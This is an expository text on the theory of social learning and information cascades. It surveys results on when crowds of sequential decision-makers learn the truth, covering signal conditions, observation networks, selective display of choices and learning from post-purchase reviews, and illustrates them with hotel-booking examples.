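With two quality levels, whether the crowd can go wrong depends only on the signals. With three or more, it also depends on visitors' preferences and sometimes on the prior.

Suppose that a hotel can be poor, middling or excellent (levels 1, 2 and 3), and that a visitor's impression is the level plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An extremely high impression makes her almost certain that the hotel is excellent, and an extremely low one makes her almost certain that it is poor. But no impression can make her almost certain that it is middling, because if she starts out thinking the three levels equally likely, even the strongest evidence for middling, an impression of exactly 2, raises its probability to only 45 percent. These signals therefore don't meet the unboundedness condition that guarantees learning whatever people's preferences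 are.

In *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a weaker condition, which they call excludability. It holds for two options, A and B, if some signals can make a visitor arbitrarily sure that the true level is one where A is better rather than one where B is better, and other signals can do the reverse. If it holds for every pair of options, the crowd learns to choose correctly whatever its prior. For example, a visitor who prefers an independent hotel to a chain whenever the independent is above a certain standard only needs to tell higher levels from lower ones, and normally distributed impressions let her do that.

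Learning fails for travellers who want a middling hotel, because they find a poor one unpleasant and an excellent one overpriced. They book only if the hotel is more likely to be middling than not. If they start out thinking the three levels are equally likely, no impression raises the probability of middling above 45 percent, so everyone goes to the chain even if the hotel is middling.

Excludability is sufficient for learning, but it is not necessary when there are more than two options. Chen shows this with investors considering a share that may be undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. They want to buy it if it is undervalued, hoping for a rebound, or if it is overvalued, hoping to ride the bubble. If they can only buy or not buy, they are in the same position as the travellers, and a crowd of buyers can form whatever the truth. Chen then lets them sell, which is the best choice if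 the share is overvalued. Investors with very high signals now sell, others learn from how often this happens, and the crowd learns the truth from every prior. Excludability still fails because the option to sell doesn't change the comparison between buying and not buying.

Chen's own condition, escapability, holds if, for every option, signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence that the option is not the best one. If it fails, the crowd can go wrong from at least one prior. A weaker version compares single levels and requires that, for each option, signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence for any level where the option is not best over any level where it is. If even this fails, the crowd can go wrong from every prior that gives each level some chance. In the example with three options, Chen replaces the normal noise with Gumbel noise, which is skewed and has a fatter upper tail.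 No signal can then favour fair value over undervaluation by a factor of more than about 2.7, so once the public is confident enough that the share is undervalued, everyone buys regardless of their signal.

Between these two cases, whether society learns can depend on the prior. In Chen's example, put in terms of hotels, travellers want a middling hotel. Half of them receive evidence only on whether the hotel is poor or middling, and the other half only on whether it is overpriced or middling. If middling is the least likely of the three levels under the prior, a traveller who rules out "poor" still thinks "overpriced" at least as likely as "middling", so she goes to the chain, and so does everyone else forever. Otherwise, the crowd learns the truth from almost every prior.

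The exceptions are exactly balanced priors. From probabilities of 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14, a run of visitors who choose the chain can move the public belief towards probabilities of one third each, where signals stop mattering. From 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14, the same run would move it towards certainty that the hotel is poor. If the hotel is middling, somebody will eventually break that run. Chen's result refutes a conjecture by Kartik and colleagues that the prior does not matter when people have two options.

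It is less clear how much weight this example deserves, because Chen also shows that an arbitrarily small change in the signals, in one direction, lets the crowd go wrong from every prior. Whether the crowd learns depends only on escapability, and not on the prior, if quality levels have an order, each option is the best one on an unbroken range of levels, and signals meet the same ordering condition as in the theorem on star ratings. A choice between a hotel and a known alternative, where higher quality is always better, fits this description.

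### How many mistakes on the way

Visitors who will all choose correctly in the end may still make a great many mistakes first. In the terms of *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023), learning is efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found the exact condition:

∫₀¹ 1/F(x) dx < ∞

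Here F(x) is the probability that a visitor's private belief is x or lower, averaged over the two quality levels. The condition is about the behaviour of F near zero, that is, about how often visitors have very strong evidence. (With symmetric signals, strong good news is as common as strong bad news.)

A rough calculation shows where the integral comes from. Let x be the chance that the crowd's favourite is the wrong hotel. A visitor breaks with the crowd only if her signal alone puts the favourite's chance of being right below x. Averaged equally over the cases where the favourite is right and where it is wrong, such signals have probability F(x). When x is small, nearly all of them occur when the favourite is wrong, where their probability is about 2F(x). Each visitor who follows the crowd therefore lowers x by a fraction 2F(x). Lowering x by dx takes dx/(2xF(x)) visitors, and each is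 wrong with probability x, so they make dx/(2F(x)) mistakes. Adding these up over all x gives half of the integral.

For the unbounded pair, private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F(x) = x. The integral of 1/x from ε to 1 is ln(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. The expected number of mistakes is therefore infinite, even though the crowd is certain to learn the right answer.

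Under the updating rule, each decision adds at most 2 to the odds in favour of either hotel. After n visitors the odds are therefore at most 2n + 1 to 1, and the nth visitor is wrong with probability at least 1/(2n + 2). The expected number of mistakes is at least 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + …, a sum that grows without limit but slowly, reaching about 6.7 for the first million visitors and 10 for the first billion. The number of mistakes also varies widely between crowds. Most crowds make few, but a poor hotel gets n bookings in a row from the start with a probability of about 1/(πn). About one poor hotel in 32 gets ten in a row, and one in 3,100 gets a thousand.

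Efficient learning requires strong signals to be much more common. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) considers distributions for which F(x) behaves like x^α near zero. Learning is efficient if α is below 1 and inefficient otherwise, including for the unbounded pair, where α is exactly 1. In the standard example with α at one half, 6.4 percent of visitors would be at least 99 percent sure that the hotel is bad before looking at anyone else's choice, compared with 1 percent for the unbounded pair. Photographs and a map seem unlikely to make that many visitors so sure.

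*On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning* (Kavaler, 2019) goes further and describes families of distributions with tails thick enough that, for any chosen level of confidence, a single time limit holds for the whole family. The unbounded pair also narrowly fails to meet that condition.

### Decisions compared with public signals

If visitors could see one another's scores, they would learn exponentially fast. Rosenberg and Vieille's supplement analyses this benchmark with the function ln ∫ f_H(s)^λ f_L(s)^(1−λ) ds, where f_H and f_L are the densities under high and low quality. The function's minimum determines how fast the chance of error falls. For the unbounded pair, the minimum is ln(π/4), at λ = 1/2, so each extra visitor multiplies the bound on the chance of error by about 0.785. After a hundred visitors, the chance of error is below one in sixty billion, compared with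 at least one in 202 if visitors see only decisions. With public scores, the expected total number of mistakes is less than two, even with infinitely many visitors.

Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, proved that people always learn more slowly from earlier visitors' decisions than from their signals. When signals are public, the logarithm of the public odds on the right answer grows in proportion to the number of visitors. When only decisions are public, it grows more slowly, although for some signal distributions the growth is as close to proportional as one likes.

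Normally distributed signals, the usual choice in applied work, are nowhere near that fast. If the signal has mean +1 under high quality, mean −1 under low quality and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the public odds after t visitors grows like

(2√2/σ) × √(ln t)

With σ = 2, a single visitor is right 69 percent of the time, which is about the accuracy of the signals in the earlier examples. Under their updating rule, a thousand bookings in a row raise the odds that the hotel is good to only about 50 to 1, and a million raise them to about 260 to 1. On average, the private impressions of eleven visitors would provide as much evidence as those million bookings. Bookings add so little because very strong normal signals are extremely rare. When the hotel is poor but the odds are 50 to 1 that it is good, only about three visitors in ten thousand have a signal bad enough to send them to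 the chain.

When private signals are normally distributed, the expected time until the last mistake is infinite because runs of wrong choices can be very long. There are rarely many such runs, since Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that, for any signal distribution, a large number of switches between the options is exponentially unlikely. If strong signals are common enough, the runs are short and the expected time is finite, which disproves Sørensen's earlier conjecture that it is always infinite.

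These results make the distinction between bounded and unbounded signals less important in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish a distribution with extremely rare, extremely strong signals from one without them. They also cite Gale's observation that very slow learning may look just like learning that has stopped. If the crowd is still wrong after a million bookings, the next traveller gains little from the fact that it would eventually correct itself.

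Brandl and colleagues attribute the slow learning to visitors' incentives. A planner who could set how strong a signal must be before a visitor breaks with the crowd could make learning efficient using only yes-or-no decisions, at least for the distributions they study. Visitors who choose for themselves rely on the crowd too much for learning to be efficient, and neither selective disclosure nor a finite subsidy budget can fully correct this.

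## Learning when only some earlier decisions are visible

In the models so far, every visitor sees all earlier choices in order. Booking sites show only the last few bookings, the choices of a visitor's friends, or the rooms that sold. Two visitors may therefore see different people's choices, so they no longer share a public belief. The martingale argument does not apply here because it requires a common record.

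*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2011) analyses learning when visitors may see only some earlier choices. A visitor's neighbourhood is the set of earlier visitors whose choices she sees, and all the neighbourhoods together form the observation network. Neighbourhoods may be random, and they are independent of one another. Everyone knows the probabilities, but only the visitor herself knows whom she saw. She also knows each person's place in the queue.

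Even in a small network, an extra booking can make a later visitor think a hotel is less likely to be good. Suppose private signals follow the unbounded pair from the previous section. The first visitor chooses alone, the next six each see only her choice, and the eighth sees all seven choices. The first goes to the chain, and three of the six follow her. If the independent hotel is poor, she was right, and each of the six would have followed her with probability 15/16. If it is good, she was wrong, and each would have followed her with probability only 9/16. Three dissenters out of six are much more likely if she was wrong, so the eighth visitor puts the probability that the independent hotel is good at 0.96. If the first visitor had booked the independent hotel and three of the six had followed her, that probability would be 0.04.

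### Imitate, then improve

Because exact beliefs are hard to work out, Acemoglu and colleagues look for a minimum on how often each visitor chooses correctly. A visitor can copy the choice of one person she sees, which makes her right as often as that person. She can do better by switching whenever her own signal is strong enough to outweigh the copied choice. A Bayesian visitor does at least as well as she would by following this rule, because she could have used it. Economists call this the improvement principle.

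With the unbounded pair, the gain has a simple formula. Let e be the chance that the earlier visitor was wrong. The later one corrects a wrong choice with probability 1 − (1 − e)² and spoils a right one with probability e². Her own chance of being wrong is therefore

e(1 − e)² + (1 − e)e² = e − e²

If each visitor sees only the previous visitor's decision, the chance of a mistake falls from 1/4 to 3/16 to about 0.15, and eventually shrinks like 1/n for the nth visitor. Seeing the decision of one randomly chosen earlier visitor is much less useful, because that visitor may have come long ago, when people knew less.

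| Place in the queue | Chance of a mistake, seeing the previous visitor | Chance of a mistake, seeing one random earlier visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.3% |

Both columns go to zero, but the second does so slowly, at a rate of 1/ln n. A visitor who sees only the previous choice does surprisingly well. The hundredth such visitor is wrong about once in 106 times, and even with the full record the hundredth visitor would be wrong at least once in 202 times.

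With bounded signals, accuracy eventually stops improving. Suppose signals are 70 percent accurate and each visitor sees only the previous choice. The second visitor's signal either agrees with the first visitor's choice or cancels it out, so she is right 70 percent of the time, and so is everyone after her. If visitors could see the full record, the crowd's accuracy would rise to 84.5 percent.

### Expanding observations

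Improvements add up only if later visitors see people who are further along the queue. Acemoglu and colleagues call this condition expanding observations. For every fixed position K, the probability that visitor n sees nobody from position K onwards must go to zero as n grows. Learning fails without this condition, whatever the signals. When the condition holds and signals are unbounded, the probability that visitor n chooses correctly goes to one as n grows.

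The condition is easy to meet. It fails if a page permanently shows only the first ten guests' choices, since a million later visitors would all rely on those ten. If the page adds the latest booking, the condition holds, even though everyone still sees the first ten. Visitors know which choices are old and give them the right weight. In an earlier model by Smith and Sørensen, people cannot tell whose choices they see, and learning fails if any one person appears too often in the samples.

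Learning can also fail when visitors see random samples of earlier choices. Suppose visitor n sees each earlier visitor's choice independently with probability 3/(n − 1). She sees three choices on average, but about 5 percent of visitors see none, however long the queue gets. Those visitors have only their own signals, so learning fails. More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues show that when the probability is A/(n − 1)^C, for positive constants A and C, visitors learn if C is below 1 but not if C is 1 or more.

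### How hiding choices can help

When signals are bounded, learning fails if everyone sees the full record, if everyone sees at most one earlier choice, or if everyone sees a limited number of choices that become ever more recent. But Acemoglu and colleagues found networks in which it succeeds. In the simplest one, visitor n sees nothing with a small probability r(n) and otherwise sees the full record. Learning then requires that r(n) go to zero and that the sum of all the r(n) be infinite.

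Suppose each visitor's signal is right 70 percent of the time and the crowd has settled on the independent hotel. Only a visitor who saw no earlier decisions would now choose the chain, so others can infer her signal from her choice without knowing in advance that she saw nothing. Her choice has a likelihood ratio of 3/7 for the independent hotel being better rather than the chain. A booking at the independent hotel is very weak evidence, because it probably came from someone following the crowd, but a long unbroken run of such bookings slowly adds up. The mechanism resembles that of Peres and colleagues' independent visitors, except that here the site creates the independence by withholding the record.

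If the site hid the record from visitors at fixed positions, such as the prime numbers, instead of at random, those visitors would keep making mistakes forever. With random hiding, the chance that the nth visitor has to decide alone goes to zero as n grows. Learning can still take a long time. Under the schedule r(n) = 1/n, which meets both conditions, only about 14 of the first million visitors would decide alone.

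People can also overcome weak signals by watching one another repeatedly. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2018) studies people who keep revising their choices as they see their neighbours' latest ones. If every link runs both ways and no single strength of private belief has positive probability, a large connected group almost certainly learns the truth, even with bounded signals. Learning can fail when some links run only one way. Mossel and colleagues describe a "royal family" of five whom everyone watches, while only one of the five watches anyone outside. If signals are weak and all five start out wrong, the public follows them, and the chance of this does not shrink as the public grows. Travellers who book once and leave are closer to the one-way case.

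Whether a site should hide choices depends on how common strong signals are. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by how often the last visitor is right. The first M visitors decide without seeing anyone else's choice, and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. With some probability, a private signal proves the truth; otherwise it is right with probability p.

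When visitors decide alone, each choice reflects that visitor's own signal. But when a visitor can see a crowd and goes against it, later visitors learn that she had unusually strong evidence, which a choice made alone would not reveal. Suppose p = 0.7 and the number of visitors is odd. If conclusive signals occur less than about 12 percent of the time, the last visitor does best when all the others decide alone. If they occur more than about 32 percent of the time, she does best when everyone sees all earlier choices. In between, some intermediate M may be best. This comparison leaves out the harm to the visitors who had to decide alone.

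### Not knowing what other people saw

In these networks, a visitor who sees someone learns nothing about whom that person had seen. Lobel and Sadler (2015), in *Information diffusion in networks through social learning*, drop this assumption. They use Banerjee's restaurant example and imagine a long queue outside one restaurant. The people in the queue may have chosen the restaurant independently, or they may all have followed a tour leader off a bus.

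The difference can be large even with two people. If two friends book independently, each on a 70 percent signal, their bookings multiply the odds by 5.4. If the second simply copied the first, the factor is 2.3. A visitor who thinks the two cases equally likely should use

(0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1

Someone who knows the friends better would draw a different conclusion from the same two bookings. Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, add a related trade-off. A visitor learns more from one like-minded friend's choice than from the choice of one person with different tastes. But the choices of several like-minded friends soon become redundant, while those of people with different tastes are more independent.

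Full learning is a demanding standard, so the 2015 paper also uses a weaker one called diffusion. Information diffuses if late visitors do at least as well as an outside expert who always gets one of the strongest signals available. For example, if most buyers know nothing about a gadget but a few are 95 percent sure, diffusion means that eventually everyone is right at least 95 percent of the time. Ordinary cascades meet this standard. When neighbourhoods are independent, information diffuses if and only if the network has expanding observations. When they are correlated, information may not diffuse even in a well-connected network.

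In one of Lobel and Sadler's examples, visitors come in successive waves. One random member of each wave sees no earlier choices. Everyone else sees the choices of two people from the previous wave, the one who saw no earlier choices and one who saw some, but cannot tell which is which. When the two choices differ, they cancel out and the visitor relies on her own signal. With the unbounded pair, this happens to about three visitors in ten, and the error rate among visitors who see earlier choices levels off at about 10 percent. A label showing which of the two had seen earlier choices would let that rate go to zero.

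In another example, each member of a growing crowd sees only one earlier choice, the first visitor's. Later visitors see the crowd's choices but not the first visitor's. For some signals, the crowd splits evenly whenever the first visitor chose the worse hotel. A later visitor who sees thousands of evenly split choices learns that the first visitor made a mistake but not which hotel she chose.

Correlation alone does not cause these failures. Lobel and Sadler show that information diffuses if each visitor can pick someone to rely on whose own sources are about as predictable as they were before the visitor saw whom she could observe, and if the resulting chains of reliance keep getting longer. The result covers networks in which people with many followers attract still more. A visitor who sees a popular person there can infer something about the people who came after that person, but nothing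 about whom that person saw. The result also covers any site that is known to always show the previous visitor's choice, whatever else it shows.

### Displays that favour bookings

A different problem arises when a site lists bookings but omits people who looked and left, because whether a visitor's choice appears then depends on the choice itself. Zhao shows that this breaks the first step of the improvement principle. Suppose earlier visitors are right 90 percent of the time, and the site shows a booking with probability 0.8 and a refusal (choosing the chain) with probability 0.1. Of a hundred visitors to a good hotel, it shows about 72 bookings and one refusal. Of a hundred visitors to a poor one, it shows about eight bookings and nine refusals. Someone who copies a randomly chosen displayed visitor is right about 99 percent of the time if the hotel is good but only 53 percent if it is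 poor. Her average is 76 percent, well below the 90 percent accuracy of earlier visitors. If the site showed only bookings, she would always book and be right half the time, however well informed the others were.

Visitors can correct for this if they know the display rule. If they also know who came before them, a missing choice is evidence too. In the same example, an earlier visitor's choice is missing with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 if the hotel is good and 0.83 if it is poor. The likelihood ratio is about 1/3, so a missing choice lowers a belief of 0.5 that the hotel is good to about 0.25. If the site always showed bookings and never showed refusals, a missing choice would always be a refusal.

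Zhao's condition for learning, expanding detectability, therefore depends on whichever choice the site is more likely to show. Let bᵢ and rᵢ be the probabilities that visitor t sees visitor i's choice if it was a booking or a refusal. For every fixed K,

(1 − max(b, r) for visitor K + 1) × … × (1 − max(b, r) for visitor t − 1) → 0 as t grows

With two quality levels, two options and signals that are unbounded in both directions, visitors learn the truth if and only if this condition holds. The condition reduces to expanding observations when the site treats both choices alike, but otherwise learning can succeed even where observations do not expand. Suppose the site shows only the previous visitor's choice, and only if it was a booking. A poor hotel's page will eventually be blank for almost everyone, but each visitor still learns exactly what the previous one did, because a blank page means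 that the previous visitor did not book.

When there are more than two options, Zhao's sufficient condition depends on the second-lowest display probability, because visitors can identify one hidden option by elimination but not two.

All this requires visitors to know how many people came before them. Few booking sites show how many people looked at a hotel and left, so the absence of a booking may mean that someone decided against the hotel or that nobody looked at it.

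### Correcting the counts

Many pages give only totals. Zhao shows that visitors can still learn if the display probabilities are the same for everyone and at most one option is never shown. The correction, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting, divides each count by the probability of being shown:

estimated number = number shown / probability of being shown

If a page shows 400 bookings and 50 refusals, and each booking has a 0.8 probability of being shown and each refusal 0.1, then about 400/0.8 = 500 people booked and about 50/0.1 = 500 refused. Bookings make up 89 percent of the decisions shown, but only about half of visitors booked.

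The typical error is about 11 for the estimate of bookings but 67 for the estimate of refusals, because each refusal on the page is counted as ten. A visitor who knows that a thousand people came before her can estimate refusals more accurately by subtracting the estimated 500 bookings from 1,000, which reduces the typical error to about 11. Zhao also uses subtraction to recover the number for an option that the site never shows.

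The corrected shares let visitors imitate earlier ones again. If the estimated share who booked is one half, a visitor who books with probability one half does about as well as a randomly chosen earlier visitor, and she can do better by also using her own signal. An even split does not by itself mean that the hotel is as likely to be good as bad. The error in the estimated share shrinks like 1/√t as the queue grows.

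If the site changes its rule over time, totals alone are not enough to make this correction. For example, 400 displayed bookings could come from 500 bookings shown at a rate of 0.8 or 1,000 shown at a rate of 0.4.

Visitors also have to know the display rule precisely. Zhao proves that for any error in the perceived probabilities, however small, learning fails under some display rules where visitors with correct beliefs would have learned. In the proof, the site never shows refusals and shows almost all bookings, but visitors think it shows every booking. They therefore mistake each hidden booking for a refusal by someone who had seen the whole history.

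Suppose that 1 percent of bookings are missing, signals follow the unbounded pair, and the hotel is good. A visitor who wrongly infers that the previous visitor refused puts the odds at 2 to 1 or more against the hotel. She then goes to the chain with probability at least 4/9, so this error alone sends at least 0.44 percent of visitors to the wrong hotel, no matter how many came before.

That loss is small, but it is only a lower bound, because wrong refusals also mislead later visitors. The proof shows that a longer record cannot make up for a mistake about how the site selects which decisions to show, but it does not show that every display rule is as vulnerable to such a mistake.

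### When only some people enter the record

A site can also lose information because of who contributes. Kovalenko and Lukyanov (2026), in *Who Enters the Record?*, study a service that charges for access to earlier recommendations and records only its customers' choices. Suppose the record starts with one recommendation that is right 75 percent of the time, and access costs a tenth of the value of a correct decision. Only people who are less than 65 percent sure of their own judgement will pay. They all copy the recommendation because their own evidence is too weak to contradict it, so the record grows but never becomes more than 75 percent reliable.

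A richer starting record can improve, but only up to a point, even if private signals are unbounded. At this price, nobody who is more than 90 percent sure would pay even for perfect information, so customers' signals are bounded. By the two-signal principle, later choices can therefore never take the record beyond odds of 81 to 1. This limit would disappear if the service also recorded a constant share of non-customers' choices, however small, because the people with the strongest signals do not pay.

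Kovalenko and Lukyanov propose another remedy that relies only on customers. Each customer makes a preliminary choice before seeing the record and a revised one afterwards, and the service keeps both. A lottery occasionally puts the preliminary choice into effect, which gives customers a reason to make it honestly. Because the preliminary choices are independent, the record eventually reveals the truth even with bounded signals.

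In their example, the lottery picks the preliminary choice 5 percent of the time. At first this lowers the accuracy of decisions across the whole population from 72.7 to 72.2 percent. Accuracy reaches 82 percent after twelve customers and 98 percent in the long run. The rule works only if the service can hold people to the lottery's result, because a traveller who could cancel the preliminary booking for free would have little reason to choose it carefully.

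## Learning from reviews written after purchase

Kovalenko and Lukyanov's service needs a lottery because customers who have seen the record mostly repeat it. Reviews written after purchase depend less on the record, because even a traveller who followed the crowd when booking can report on her own stay.

Acemoglu and colleagues model a site whose reviewers report only how satisfied they were, which rules out herding in reviews but not in purchases. If a hotel's reputation becomes bad enough, everybody stops booking, so nobody writes new reviews.

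The results below need not apply to reviewers like Krishnamurthy and Hoiles's, who take a hotel's reputation into account when they rate it.

### Taste, surprise and satisfaction

Customers arrive one at a time, and each decides once whether to buy. Quality, Q, is 1 if the hotel is good and 0 if it is poor, and the prior odds are even. A customer who books ends up with satisfaction

u = θ + ζ + Q − m

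Her taste, θ, is how well the hotel suits her, judged by what she can see before booking, such as its location and style. The surprise, ζ, is the part of her experience that she discovers only by staying and that differs between guests, such as noisy neighbours or a free upgrade. The price is m. Tastes and surprises vary independently from one customer to the next. Everyone knows how they are distributed, but nobody can see another customer's taste or surprise.

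Unlike the visitors in the cascade models, this customer has no private signal about quality before she books. She knows that she likes hotels by the sea, but not whether this one is well run. For that she relies on the public belief, q, which is also the quality she expects, since Q is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. She therefore books if

θ + E[ζ] + q − m ≥ 0

where E[ζ] is the average surprise. It is zero in all the examples that follow.

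After her stay, she compares her satisfaction with a list of thresholds. The simplest version has one threshold, and she leaves a like if her satisfaction reaches it and a dislike if it does not. With a longer list, each review option covers a band of satisfaction, and guests in the middle band leave no review. Acemoglu and colleagues derive such thresholds both for guests who want to express satisfaction or annoyance and for guests who want to influence the next customer. When guests want to influence the next customer, the thresholds change with the hotel's reputation, but readers can infer how, and the main results still hold.

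### Updating on a like or a dislike

Suppose the site shows the full history of reviews. A reader can then work out the public belief at the time of each booking, because she sees everything the guest saw. That tells her which tastes would have led to a booking, and so how likely each review was:

new public odds = old public odds × P(review | Q = 1, q) / P(review | Q = 0, q)

Suppose tastes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, surprises are spread evenly between −3 and 3, the price is 0, and guests leave a like if their satisfaction is at least 0. A guest with taste θ then leaves a like with probability (3 + θ + Q)/6. Visitors book if their taste is at least −q, so the average taste among guests is (1 − q)/2. The share of guests who leave a like is therefore (7 − q + 2Q)/12.

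| Public belief at booking | Visitors who book | Likes if poor | Likes if good | Likelihood ratio of a like | Likelihood ratio of a dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% | 58% | 75% | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 54% | 71% | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| near 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 1.33 | 0.67 |

A decision not to book has a likelihood ratio of 1, unlike a refusal in the cascade models, which could reveal a bad signal. Not booking shows only that the visitor's taste was below −q, and taste is independent of quality. The site can therefore omit visitors who don't book without misleading anyone. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Supplement to "Learning from Reviews"*, prove that customers still learn the truth if they see only the reviews, provided they have no idea how many people visited between one review and the next.

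Stricter thresholds for leaving a review make each review more informative. Suppose guests leave a like only if their satisfaction is at least 1 and a dislike only if it is below −1. At a public belief of 0.5, a like then has a likelihood ratio of 1.44 and a dislike one of 0.43. A third of guests stay silent whether the hotel is good or poor, so in this example silence gives no information about the hotel's quality.

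### When buying continues, and when it stops

Acemoglu and colleagues' first theorem gives the condition for learning the truth from the full history. Let θ̄ be the highest taste any customer has. If

θ̄ + E[ζ] − m ≥ 0

the public belief converges to the truth with probability one, whatever it was at the start, as long as it was not already 0 or 1. If the sum is negative, learning fails with positive probability. In words, the keenest customer must be willing to buy even when she is sure that the product is poor. The theorem also assumes that surprises vary enough for that customer sometimes to give a poor product the best review and a good product the worst, so no single review is conclusive.

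The proof starts from the fact that, if the hotel is poor, the public odds that it is good are a martingale and must converge. In the example above, whatever the public belief, each visitor to a poor hotel books it and leaves a like with probability at least 7/24, and each like multiplies the odds by at least 9/7. Because likes keep arriving and each raises the odds by more than a quarter, the odds can only converge to zero. The same reasoning applies to the odds that a good hotel is poor.

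Ifrach, Maglaras and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Social Learning from Consumer Reviews*, reach essentially the same condition in a similar model with likes and dislikes. They point out that customers who have learned a product's true quality still behave differently from one another. In the example, half of visitors still book a hotel everyone knows is poor, because it suits them, and a third of guests at a hotel everyone knows is good leave a dislike.

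Now suppose the highest taste is 0.2 and the price is 0.5. The keenest customer books only if 0.2 + q − 0.5 ≥ 0, so once q falls below 0.3, nobody books, no new reviews appear, and the public belief stays where it is. If tastes are spread evenly between −1 and 0.2 and surprises are as before, dislikes from the first three guests lower the belief from 0.5 to 0.41, 0.33 and then 0.26. A good hotel has a 6 percent chance of starting this way.

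Between about 30 and 43 percent of good hotels eventually stop getting bookings. When bookings stop, the odds that a hotel is good rather than poor are between about 0.30 and 0.43 to 1, depending on how far the last dislike took them below the cut-off. Every poor hotel eventually reaches this point, and good and poor hotels were equally common at the start, so these odds equal the share of good hotels that reach it too. If customers had known these hotels were good, 58 percent of customers would have booked.

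When buyers post reviews after purchase, only an undeserved bad reputation can persist. Guests at an overrated hotel soon report its faults, but an underrated hotel with no guests gets no new reviews to correct its reputation. In a cascade without reviews, an undeserved good reputation can persist just as easily as a bad one.

Like the requirement for unbounded signals, this condition ensures that someone always buys despite a bad reputation. It depends on taste and price rather than evidence, and it seems easier to meet. A hotel with a poor reputation may still attract people who have a meeting next door, even if they have no special knowledge of its quality. If such people are rare, however, reviews accumulate slowly.

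### The selection effect

The table also shows the selection effect. If everyone booked, a poor hotel would get 50 percent likes and a good one 67 percent. Once each hotel's reputation matches its quality, only people inclined to like the poor one still book it, and its share of likes rises to 58 percent. The good hotel stays at 67 percent, so the gap halves even though neither hotel has changed.

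Readers can undo the effect only if they account for who booked. Suppose a poor hotel with a bad reputation has a hundred reviews, 58 likes and 42 dislikes. A reader who accounts for how the reputation affected who booked multiplies the odds that the hotel is good by 9/7 for each like and 3/5 for each dislike, so the odds fall by a factor of nearly a thousand. A reader who assumes that everyone books uses 4/3 and 2/3, and the odds fall by less than a third.

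The effect is largest when there are no surprises. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a guest likes a poor hotel exactly when her taste is at least 0. If the hotel has a good name, everyone books and half the reviews are likes. If it has a bad name, only people with tastes of at least 0 book, and every review is a like. Ifrach and colleagues describe how a hotel goes from a good name to a bad one. Without surprises, a good hotel never disappoints anyone who chose to book it, so the first dislike proves that the hotel is poor. After that, only people who will like it anyway book. Hundreds of likes may follow, and a reader who saw only the overall share of likes could easily miss that the hotel is poor.

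The people who book a hotel when expectations are low are keener, so likes become rarer as its reputation improves. In the example, 75 percent of a good hotel's reviews are likes while people think it is poor, and 67 percent are once they know it is good. A manager who saw this decline might look for a nonexistent fault in the service.

Ifrach and colleagues add that likes become more common as the price rises, since only keener people will pay it. This leaves out that a higher price also makes every guest less satisfied. In the example, a price increase of 0.1 raises guests' average taste by 0.05 but lowers each guest's satisfaction by 0.1, so likes become slightly rarer.

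The order of reviews also matters. Ifrach and colleagues prove that a like followed by a dislike leaves a higher public belief than the same two reviews in reverse, if the density of surprises is log-concave, as it is for uniform and normal distributions. After a like, more people are willing to book, including some the hotel suits less well, so a dislike is weaker evidence against it. After a dislike, only keener people book, so a like is weaker evidence in its favour. With two reviews the difference is negligible. Starting from even odds, the belief ends at 0.456 when the like comes first and 0.453 when the dislike does. Five likes followed by five dislikes leave it at 0.30, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.25.

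### Knowing who wrote the review

If readers could see each reviewer's taste, the selection effect would disappear because they would no longer have to guess who had booked. In the example, a like from a guest with a taste of −0.3, who had doubts about the hotel, has a likelihood ratio of 1.37, compared with 1.26 for a like from an enthusiast with a taste of 0.8. A dislike is stronger evidence when it comes from the enthusiast, with a ratio of 0.55 compared with 0.70 for the doubtful guest.

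Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the full review history is visible, any extra information about reviewers makes learning at least as fast as it would be without it, even if the information doesn't reveal their exact tastes. They note that Amazon, for example, may show separately how readers interested in economics and readers interested in climate science rated a book about both. This speeds up learning if the site also shows the overall ratings. If a site shows only one group's reviews and suppresses the rest, learning may be slower than with no breakdown.

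### A seller who sets the price

The price determines who buys. Ifrach and colleagues let the seller set a new price for each visitor. The seller knows no more about quality than the customers do, so they cannot infer anything about it from the price. Each sale costs the seller an amount c.

On average, reviews benefit such a seller. Suppose that tastes are again spread between −1 and 1 and that a sale costs her nothing. The most profitable price for a single visitor is (1 + q)/2. At a public belief of 0.5, she earns 0.28 per visitor at this price. If customers learn that the hotel is good, she earns 0.5, and if they learn that it is poor, 0.125. The two outcomes are equally likely, so she can expect about 0.31 per visitor from informed customers, compared with 0.28 if nobody ever learned. Reviews reduce the profit of a seller whose hotel turns out to be poor, but she did not know its quality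 at the start.

Learning also succeeds in this case, because a price of 0.5 attracts a quarter of visitors even at the worst belief. Learning can fail, however, when sales are costly. Suppose the highest taste is 0.2 and each sale costs the seller 0.5. The keenest customers will pay at most 0.2 + q, so every sale loses money once q is below 0.3.

The seller may keep selling at a loss for a while, because a sale can bring her a good review. At a belief of 0.28, she can sell to the keenest customers for 0.47, which is 0.03 below her cost. If one of them leaves a like, the belief rises to about 0.35, and the keenest customers will pay up to 0.55. Ifrach and colleagues give a condition under which the best plan is to start by selling below cost.

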